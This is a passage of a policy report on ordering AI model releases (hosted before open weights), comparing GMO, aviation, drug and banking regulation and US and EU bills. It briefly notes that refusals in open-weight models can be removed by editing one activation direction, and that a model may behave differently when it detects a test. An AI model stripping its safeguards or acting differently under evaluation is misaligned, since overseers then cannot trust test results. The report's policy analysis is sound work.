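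The Chinese company Moonshot AI voluntarily followed roughly this order, but moved quickly. It launched Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026 (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*) and published the weights on July 27 (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Ten days is long enough to find an obvious fault, but shorter than the average of two weeks it took to patch the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found.

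### Europe's rule for genetically modified organisms

The closest legal precedent concerns crops and other organisms that can reproduce and spread after release. The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) recognises that the effects of release may be irreversible. Its preamble therefore sets out a "step by step" principle, under which developers gradually reduce containment and increase the scale of release. They take each step only if experience so far indicates that it is safe.

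A new crop normally starts in a laboratory or greenhouse, under separate rules for contained use. The developer then needs a national authority's consent for a field trial. Before selling the crop, the developer must complete satisfactory field tests in ecosystems the crop could affect and get consent again. If someone releases an organism without authorisation, the government must act to end the release.

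Von Kries and Winter write in *Legal implications of the step-by-step principle* that the step-by-step principle isn't a separate condition for approval under EU law because it appears only in the preamble. Austria made it binding in its own law, while Germany requires only that risk assessments draw on experience from earlier steps.

Authorities can demand the results of earlier trials and refuse approval if important evidence is missing. But they can't order a company to run tests during a field trial just to inform the next step. Von Kries and Winter warn that a company saying it noticed no harm doesn't prove there was none, since it may not have run the right tests. An open-weights-last rule would have the same weakness if it required three months of hosted use without specifying what the developer must measure.

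Very few crops completed the sequence. Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, counted 2,555 notifications of field trials of genetically modified plants between 1991 and 2018, but only three plants authorised for cultivation. Many of the trials were only for research, so the two counts don't give a failure rate. The only plant still available to farmers was first approved in 1998, before the directive existed.

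New trials fell by 89% over the last eight years of that period, to about ten a year. Ichim, who wants looser rules, partly blames the directive but also mentions hostile activists and vandalism. *Transgenic Potatoes for Potato Cyst Nematode Control Can Replace Pesticide Use*, a paper by the scientists behind one British trial, criticizes the directive for demanding similarly detailed data for small research trials and large commercial ones. If that is right, the law discouraged the small early tests that its principle depends on. An AI rule should make the hosted stage easy to enter and save its heaviest demands for publishing the weights.

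The comparison with AI fails at the field trial. A company can plant one field and watch its edges, but it can't be confident that a small release of weights will stay small, because one recipient can copy the file to everyone else. A hosted model is more like a plant in a greenhouse, and publishing its weights skips the field trial.

### GPT-2

In its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI published weights at every stage rather than only at the last. It released a model with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Between stages, OpenAI could decide not to release the next model, but it couldn't take back the weights it had already published.

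In August OpenAI said that findings from an outside research partner, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could still change its plan to publish the largest one. By November, OpenAI had these results:

- People surveyed by researchers at Cornell University rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model.
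- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.
- OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone.
- OpenAI had found no strong evidence of actual misuse, though it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

The small rise in credibility made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest model. Other developers had also released larger language models since August, so holding it back would have achieved little. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give other researchers a test case of a complete staged release.

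Some people thought OpenAI had overstated the danger. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review. His institute had also released its own language model, Grover, in stages.

*Staged release*, an online post, argues that small advances hardly need staging until they could enable catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra suggests that models have since reached that point in cybersecurity. The mild outcome with GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence that staging would be unnecessary now.

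### How far open models are behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open and closed models on December 3, using an index of general ability. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

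Raschka counted only publicly available closed models, so the gap to the best restricted or unreleased models is probably larger. The gap also seems larger for cyberattack and defence. In October, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

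The size of the gap affects how much a hosted stage would help. In the earlier patching example, maintainers release a patch 54 days after defenders get a model, and half of the machines still unpatched install it every 30 days. Suppose defenders start with a public closed model, and attackers have to wait for the weights of an equally capable open one.

| Gap between closed and open models | Machines protected when weights appear | With an extra 90-day hosted stage |
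|---|---|---|
| 64 days | 21% | 90% |
| 195 days, or about six and a half months | 96% | Over 99% |

A hosted stage helps most when open models are close behind. The extra 90 days would also help more at the longer gap if maintainers took longer than in this example, as many did in Glasswing.

### What the rule would cost

Open weights let outsiders study a model in ways that a hosted service usually doesn't. Researchers used them to discover that changing a single direction in a model's internal activity could remove its refusals. Thinking Machines says researchers understood this weakness only because they could study open weights directly. A hosted stage would delay such discoveries by a few months. Developers could give selected researchers the weights earlier, but would then be deciding who examines their models.

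Open models also put pressure on prices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on one index and cost 60% as much. A 90-day delay would be expensive for companies competing this way. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days after those of K3, so with such a delay, a model could remain closed for most of its time as its company's best.

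The rule would be particularly hard on developers that can't run a hosted service. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that serving a model requires computing infrastructure. Krywko reports that even Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launching K3 because demand exceeded its capacity. A university or public research group might have no hosted service at all. A cloud company could host the model for it, but the weights could then leak from that company too.

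The most serious objection is that an American or European rule wouldn't stop Chinese companies from publishing weights at home. When Amazon published Ergo on December 1, people had been able to download the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro for almost four weeks. Keeping Ergo on a hosted service for three months would probably have protected very few people.

This objection is much weaker for a model with dangerous abilities that no downloadable model has. A rule limited to such models would exempt Inkling and probably Ergo but cover a model like Mythos 5. It would delay the first open release of a new dangerous ability without holding back models that only match those already downloadable. A foreign developer could still release a model with that ability first.

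### The gap in the American order

The US framework completed in August instead excludes open models and specifies that nothing in it restricts them after release, according to Mitchell. Its sequence of release to government, then partners, then the public therefore applies only to models that a developer could withdraw. A developer can publish the weights of an equally capable model on its first day without showing it to the government or defenders.

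It still makes sense to review open models before publication, even though there is little point in restricting weights that people have already downloaded. The framework is voluntary, so officials could invite developers of open models to submit them for review without banning anything. Officials would first have to involve more of these developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left smaller and open-source companies out of its August briefings.

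The omission matters less while open models trail by months, because the government has usually been able to examine a closed model with similar abilities first. But if the six-to-seven-month gap applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, an open model would match it by early November, with most of the reported flaws still unpatched. If an open model ever took the lead, attackers and defenders would get its new abilities on the same day.

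## Who could enforce an order of release on AI developers

The American framework works only if developers choose to take part. To make an order of release binding, a government would have to define which models and stages it covers and detect when a developer skips a stage. It would also need an agency that can decide in time whether a model may move to the next stage, a penalty strong enough to deter a very rich company, and a quick appeals process. Most existing laws and bills require tests or reports and leave the order of release to the developer.

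### Defining the models and stages

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Regulators can measure computing fairly easily, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it. The threshold would therefore have to fall over time, but the bill lets the regulator only raise it (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

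The bill reserves its heavier duties for developers that, over three years, have both spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned revenue of more than $50 million. A company that used a powerful model only for its own research might have no revenue and so avoid those duties. The regulatory framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would close this gap. It would apply to companies that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

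Stages are harder to define than models. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This separates testers from customers, but it treats a hospital with early access the same as a member of the public. An ordering requirement would have to divide deployment further, for instance by the number of users or by whether the developer has vetted them.

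The bill's definition of a "substantial modification" comes closer to describing a move between stages. It covers a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, if the change calls for a new risk assessment. The developer would then have to publish a new report on the model, but could do so on the same day it releases the weights.

Vague terms can delay a law for years. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report cyber incidents, but the country still has no settled definition of which incidents they must report. Deployment stages should be easier to define than incidents, because a regulator can count customers and check dates.

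### What outsiders can see

Anyone can see when a developer opens a model to the public or publishes its weights. If a law required 90 days of access for trusted partners before public release, the regulator would need only a registered start date to catch a developer that released its model to the public on day 60. Competitors would probably report the violation even if the regulator missed it.

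The partner stage is much less visible. Developers keep their customer lists private, and the public doesn't know who the first 20 or so customers for GPT-5.6 were. To tell whether the partners had really used the model, a regulator would need the customer list, the usage records and the right to question customers.

Outsiders can see almost nothing of how developers deploy models internally. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that neither lawmakers nor the public had meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do. The groups asked for independent examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

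The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, and the largest to give licensed private auditors access to their unredacted records at any time. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, welcomes the bill's public registry of large developers and its 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. But incident reports would reveal a skipped stage only if something went wrong.

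Government evaluators working inside a developer could see when staff started using a model. Whistleblowers could too, and Anthropic's framework would protect them from retaliation. A regulator could also compare the developer's usage logs with its computing records, since a heavily used model needs a lot of computing even if the developer never announces the model.

### What the proposals require

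OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on June 2, 2026. Khan explains that it would require CAISI to test the most capable models before their public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend fixes but not block a release, and the developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers could also share the model with outside testers before or during CAISI's review, so the government wouldn't necessarily see it first.

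Anthropic's framework relies on independent evaluators, whom developers would have to engage regularly. It offers lawmakers several options for stopping dangerous models. In one of them, an agency could act on four kinds of violation:

- The developer hasn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator didn't get enough time or access.
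- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards on.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. None of the four violations concerns the order of release, but lawmakers could easily add one that does, such as opening a model to the public before a required partner stage ends. Such a violation would suit the framework well because a court can check a date much more easily than a judgment about risk.

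The think tank Third Way proposes a fixed order of release in *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026). Models would have to be vetted before public release, and the people who defend critical infrastructure would get each model first. Either CAISI or licensed private auditors would do the vetting, and any decision to block a model would have a time limit. The proposal doesn't specify how long the defenders' stage should last or what should end it.

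Congress has several bills to choose from. The oldest, S. 2938 from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would keep an advanced AI system off the market until it met safety criteria in an Energy Department programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill went to committee in September 2025. It is partly meant to give Congress test data for later regulation, according to the text in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

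In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft also included a power to block models and would override state AI laws. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own framework, which included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

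*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three leading bills as of early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3; and the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment, but most of it would take effect only 18 months after passage, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

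California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Like the laws in New York and Illinois, it centres on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around these duties in American states and abroad. SB 53 doesn't set an order of release, but it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer committed in its framework to a partner stage before public release, California could penalise it for skipping that stage. The developer could, however, change the framework first and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

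The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold. This notice can come due before release, but the developer doesn't have to wait for approval to release the model. The Commission can test the model itself and ask the developer to restrict or recall it. The Act largely exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes.

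For certain high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act requires a conformity assessment before sale. It also lets companies try these systems on real users for up to six months beforehand, under a plan that a national authority approves. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan normally counts as approved. The trial is an early stage with its own deadline, but it is optional.

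The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The auditors could find that a company broke its own release plan, but the accord doesn't require the company to have one.

| Design | Who tests | Who may block a model | If the decision is late | Does it fix an order? |
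|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Nobody | The developer may release it | Only a government test before public release |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency or a court, for listed violations | Release goes ahead | No, it requires testing and disclosure |
| Third Way's proposal | CAISI or licensed auditors | Whichever body Congress chooses | Left open | Yes, trusted defenders come first |
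| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The developer, plus licensed auditors for the largest companies | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | Release goes ahead | No, it requires disclosure and audits |
| MONITOR Act | Independent auditors | A new regulator | The model still needs approval | Only approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | The commerce secretary | The model must still meet federal standards | Only tests before internal and external use |
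| S. 2938 | The Energy Department | The federal government | The model stays off the market | Only testing before release |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Nobody | No decision to wait for | No, it requires disclosure |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | The Commission, after release | No decision to wait for | No, it requires testing and disclosure |
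| White House accord | Auditors that companies hire | Nobody | No decision to wait for | No |

Third Way's proposal is the only one in the table that would require one group of users to get access before another, and no bill has adopted it. The voluntary framework from August has a similar order, with the government first. But as with Salvador's scheme, a regulator with the power to approve releases could create stages by approving narrow uses first. The MONITOR Act might work this way in practice.

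States could also set an order. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred new state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier developers. Bullock called the same sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because it overrode so much state law (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). Khan warns that a clause overriding state law could remove state rules years before the federal ones work. None of the three leading bills now overrides stronger state laws, and Rep. Sara Jacobs' office describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

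### Who could judge the gate

In 2024, Smith considered putting an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, or a new agency. Commerce runs export controls and already tests models, Energy has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets, and a new agency could focus on AI alone. Smith thought speed might matter more than anything else. The leading bills would put the regulator in Commerce, though *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, criticizes the July bill for doing little to set up the office that would run it.

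No agency can yet certify that a frontier model is safe. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the necessary tests don't exist and that a market of licensed auditors would attract the talent to develop them. Khan argues instead that with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the testing itself, perhaps sooner than a market could. Sexton worries that auditors who depend on developers for their fees would approve too much, and that direct government control would invite political interference.

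A gate based on time or numbers avoids some of this difficulty. An agency can check whether 50 hospitals used a model for 90 days even if nobody can prove the model safe. But this check provides much weaker assurance of safety, as the earlier calculations about clean records showed.

### When models pass by default

Under OpenAI's deadline rule, the number of evaluators matters as much as the quality of the tests. If CAISI has E teams and each test occupies one team for w weeks, it can finish at most 52E/w tests a year. If developers submit r models a year and r exceeds that limit, at least a fraction 1 − 52E/(wr) of them will pass untested.

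Suppose CAISI had 20 evaluators in four teams of five, and each test took a team four weeks. It could finish 52 tests a year. These staffing figures are invented to illustrate the problem. If each of Khan's five developers submitted a model every two months, CAISI would receive 30 a year and seem to have plenty of room. If each submitted one a month, CAISI would receive 60, and at least eight would pass by default.

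Submissions also bunch together. With a 30-day deadline, a four-week test has to start within two days, so a model that arrives when every team is busy usually can't be tested in time. The formula telephone engineers use for the share of calls that find every line busy also gives the share of models that pass untested. With a = rw/52, that share is (a^E/E!) divided by the sum of a^k/k! for k from 0 to E. This assumes that models arrive at random times and that CAISI doesn't start a test it can't finish by the deadline.

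| Models a year | Each of five developers submits | Untested with four teams | Untested with eight teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Three a year | 2% | Almost none |
| 30 | One every two months | 13% | 0.2% |
| 60 | One a month | 37% | 5% |
| 130 | One every two weeks | 65% | 34% |

At 30 models a year, about one in eight would go untested, even though the four teams would be busy only half the time. The real share could be higher because developers often launch models soon after their rivals do.

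Cutting each test to two weeks would reduce the share at 60 models a year from 37% to below 13%. A longer deadline would help when models arrive in bunches, but not if testing capacity were permanently too low. If CAISI received 60 models a year and could test only 52, the wait would eventually exceed any fixed deadline. OpenAI's blueprint would reduce the load by exempting small updates from new tests, but the size of the reduction would depend on what counts as a small update.

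If models instead had to wait until CAISI finished testing them, the same shortage would cause delays. At 60 models a year, a developer that submitted a model at the end of the first year would wait about eight weeks for testing to begin. At 130 a year, it would wait about a year and a half. Developers would have a strong reason to lobby for a bigger CAISI budget, whereas under OpenAI's rule they would benefit from a small one.

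Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISI is late, or funding that matches the workload. Drug law is another model. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund FDA reviews, and the agency has accepted target dates in return, but a drug can't go on sale just because the FDA misses a date. CAISI's budget is only $15 million a year. Sexton wants at least $100 million, but Khan doubts that even this would make it easy to hire experts, since AI companies pay them so well.

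### Penalties and appeals

Fines look small beside the revenue of a leading developer. A company with $36.5 billion in annual revenue takes in $100 million a day. The maximum fine under SB 53, $1 million per violation, is about 15 minutes of that revenue. S. 2938 would charge at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The FRONTIER Act would charge up to $1 million per violation per day, which is 1% of this company's daily revenue. The EU's maximum for general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, would be about $1.1 billion.

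Stopping the product is a much stronger sanction, as California showed when it suspended Cruise. Anthropic's proposed ban on further models would also hurt a company that depends on regular releases. A government can enforce a stop on an existing model only if the developer can still turn it off. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep that ability, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). A developer can't turn off a model once its weights are published, so for that step a government has to rely on threatening penalties beforehand.

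The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed appeal process. If the commerce secretary found an imminent risk of catastrophe, the secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to have it lifted. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

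Even so, the two orders together could keep a model off the market for 135 days, longer than Moonshot took to replace Kimi K3 with its successor. If a developer won in court after five months, its model might already have lost most of its commercial value. Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to sue for most remedies. In an emergency, the agency could impose restrictions before going to court, but they would end after a set period unless a court upheld them.

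The bill's emergency orders also wouldn't enforce an order of release, because a developer could skip a stage without creating an imminent catastrophe. Sexton makes the related criticism that the bill never requires anyone to decide before launch whether a model should be released.

### What American agencies can do now

The president can tell agencies what to do but needs a law to authorise any order that binds private companies. Congress hasn't passed a law that lets an agency set the order of release for AI models, and the June executive order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence.

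An agency could claim the power under an older law, but recent Supreme Court decisions make that risky. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret laws themselves instead of deferring to agencies' readings. Courts would probably strike down a rule that relied on a general phrase in an old statute to hold back some of the country's most valuable software.

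The Federal Trade Commission might be able to use its narrower power to act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that promised to test a model with partners first and then secretly skipped that stage could face a case. This makes a voluntary order partly enforceable, but only against developers that promise to follow one.

In June the government used export controls instead. These don't stop a company from serving Americans. Anthropic lost its American customers too, but only because it couldn't check customers' nationality quickly enough. Export controls will therefore become a weaker substitute as companies get better at verifying identity.

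Export controls also work poorly for open weights, because the rules generally exclude technology that a company has already published. The 2018 export control law exempts most decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review, so developers have very little chance to appeal. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not use export controls for that purpose.

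### The free-speech objection

American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require permission before publishing. The Cato Institute named free expression as a part of the Great American AI Act that needed closer study. Two cases about encryption software give the free-speech objection some legal support. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export such software, and posting it online counted as export. A panel of appeals judges found the requirement unconstitutional in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), though the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

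Supporters of a release rule can reply that it concerns what a model does, not what anyone says with it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, partly because the law targeted the program's function. Supporters could make a similar defence of a rule that applied only to models able to break into well-protected computers, but not of one that applied to models with certain political views.

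It is also unclear how far the First Amendment protects a model's output. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat its chatbot's words as protected speech. Even if other courts disagree, a short delay interferes much less than a ban does with would-be users' interest in receiving information.

The free speech objection is strongest for open weights, because putting a file online for anyone to study looks much more like publishing than offering a paid service does. A paid service looks like ordinary business, which governments regulate all the time. A court could distinguish weights from source code because nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument, but researchers do learn from them. An American law would therefore have the most difficulty delaying the release of open weights, which is the step that most needs to come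 last.

Procedural safeguards like those in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) would help. The case concerned a board that had to approve films before cinemas showed them. The Supreme Court required such boards to decide within a short, fixed time, to go to court if they wanted to stop a film, and to carry the burden of proof in court. In 2002 the Court relaxed these requirements for permits that don't depend on the content of speech, but a careful legislature would follow them anyway. For AI, that would mean a default between the two in the calculation above, with CAISI having to either allow the release or ask a judge for a short extension when its time ran out.

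Requiring disclosure instead of approval would reduce the First Amendment problem but not remove it. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report on how they handled categories such as hate speech. A duty to report the date of each release stage and the number of users would be much safer, because developers would have to report only facts and no opinions.

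## How the order can be met in form only

A developer could report every date and user count truthfully and still make the early stage useless. It could present a new model as an update to an old one, pick partners who are unlikely to find faults, or keep a product in "preview" after millions of people have started using it. It could also report only its best results or hire an evaluator known for being lenient. Regulators of aircraft, banks and drugs have dealt with versions of most of these problems. AI adds another problem, because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

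### New products under old names

American rules let a manufacturer change an approved aircraft without certifying the whole design again. *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations*, in the online federal code (eCFR), requires the change and the areas it affects to meet current standards, with some exceptions. *§ 21.19 Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires the manufacturer to get a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate practically everything.

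This saves a lot of pointless work, but small changes add up. The FAA tightened the rule in 2000 because manufacturers were designing fewer new aircraft and making more changes to old ones, as its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* explained at the time. A 2013 FAA document of the same title said that these earlier changes had "accumulated into significant differences from the original product".

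The Boeing 737 MAX was the 12th derivative of an aircraft from the 1960s, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending the existing certificate. Its larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way less than five months later, bringing the death toll to 346, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

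Good Morning America quoted the House Transportation Committee's conclusion that Boeing had played down MCAS's status as a "new system" to avoid closer scrutiny and more pilot training. The committee's *Final Committee Report* adds that Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016 without repeating its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. The FAA did not consider this a breach of its regulations. In December 2018 the agency estimated that the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying.

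A regulator can learn even less from AI version numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls them two forms of its "latest and most capable" model, despite the ".1". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 presented an upgrade to Opus 5 that matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on many tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, then found that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Anthropic wasn't hiding these advances, since it published test results for all of these models. But a rule that required a new early stage only when the first digit changed would not have applied to any of these advances.

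It is better to define a new model by what has changed. eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change to an aircraft as one with no appreciable effect on its weight, strength, reliability or other such characteristics, whatever the manufacturer calls it. Under a similar proposal from Anthropic, an AI developer would have to publish a new system card (a report on the model's abilities and tests) if a generally available model was materially more capable in a dangerous area than any the developer had deployed before, or had materially weaker safeguards.

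As with incident rates, small increases in a dangerous ability can add up if the regulator compares each version only with the one before. A rule triggered by a 20% rise would never apply to a developer whose models improved by 19% with each version. The regulator should therefore compare each version with the last one that went through the early stage.

Regulators would also need examples of what counts as a large change, and these can take years to agree on. In a 2020 law, Congress told the FAA to review its changed-product rule. The FAA set up a committee for this in April 2024, and the FAA's *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* (2026) shows the committee's members still voting on recommendations in July 2026.

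### Stages too small to find anything

Pilots moving from the previous 737 to the MAX had to take a course on the differences. Boeing announced in 2014 that they wouldn't need simulator training, two years before the FAA decided whether to require it. The FAA then provisionally approved a computer course that it expected to take about two hours, although Boeing had been planning for up to 16. Boeing had also removed MCAS from the training manual, so a pilot could complete the required course without learning that the system existed. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing recommended training pilots on MCAS with printed material alone, according to the House Transportation Committee.

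A partner stage for an AI model can be just as empty. Some stages leave out the riskiest activity, as when Xinja got its full banking licence before it had made a loan. Others have too few users to reveal faults reliably. The GPT-5.6 preview started with about 20 customers. If a fault affects one organisation in 50, a group of 20 has a 33% chance of including an affected one, and it takes about 150 organisations to reach 95%. If only half of the affected customers report the fault, the chance of getting at least one report from a group of 20 is 18%.

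Partners may also have reasons to keep quiet. Early access is valuable, and the developer decides who gets the next model.

Outside testing can also be limited. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. METR called the assessment preliminary and stated its limits. But if a law required only "an outside assessment", ten days of access would satisfy it just as six months would.

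A rule can prevent the emptiest stages by setting a minimum number of independent organisations and a minimum amount of use, as well as a length of time. The regulator could choose some of the partners at random from those who apply, so that the developer can't choose only friends. It could also check whether the partners are paying attention by planting ten harmless but noticeable faults in the service, with the developer's help, and counting how many they report. If they report only two, the absence of other complaints is very little evidence that the service has no other faults.

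### Previews that never end

Google kept the "beta" label on Gmail from 2004 to 2009, by which time the service had tens of millions of users. No safety rule depended on that label, but a safety rule for AI might depend on a similar one. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and within days opened it to everyone who used its chatbot, without publishing a safety report. A Google executive told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental, and that the company would publish documentation when the model became generally available. Google published a report about three weeks after the release, following criticism.

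A law could leave the same gap. The system cards in Anthropic's proposal are for models deployed for "general access", so a developer might argue that a preview with millions of users doesn't count. The proposal partly closes this gap with risk reports every six months, which would cover every model a developer serves to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. But six months is a long time to wait for the first report on a popular model.

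Late confirming trials for drugs are a similar problem. Banking regulators have used deadlines to keep new banks from staying in a restricted stage.

A deadline alone could do harm in AI, because some models should stay restricted. If a deadline forced Anthropic to release Mythos to everyone or withdraw it from defenders, either choice could make people less safe. It would be better to tie the limit to the number of users. A developer could keep a model with a small group of vetted users indefinitely, but once it passed a fixed number of users, the rules for general availability would apply, whatever the developer called the product.

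### Choosing which results to report

Drug companies need good phase 3 results to win approval, which gives them a reason to hide or adjust bad ones. In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) looked for signs of this in 12,621 p-values from the American trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, covering the main outcomes of 4,977 phase 2 and phase 3 trials. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if the drug were no different from the comparison treatment. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. *Big little lies* defines p-hacking as anything a researcher does to make a non-significant result significant.

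Adda and colleagues found no bunching of p-values just below the 5% significance threshold, which would be expected if companies often adjusted results just enough to make them significant. But the share of companies' results that were significant rose from 45.7% in phase 2 to 70.6% in phase 3. In trials run by universities, government agencies and other non-commercial sponsors, the share stayed at about 35%.

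The innocent explanation is that companies drop weak drugs after phase 2, which is one of the purposes of having phases. To measure this effect, Adda and colleagues matched phase 2 trials with later phase 3 trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how the chance of continuing depended on the phase 2 result, then gave more weight to the results of drugs likely to continue. This gave them the share of significant results to expect in phase 3 if companies did nothing but drop weak drugs.

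| Companies | Rise in significant results from phase 2 to phase 3 | Share of the rise explained by dropping weak drugs | Unexplained rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.9 percentage points | Just over half | About 12 points |
| Ten largest | 21.9 points | About 85% | 3.4 points |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 points | About 29% | 18.4 points |

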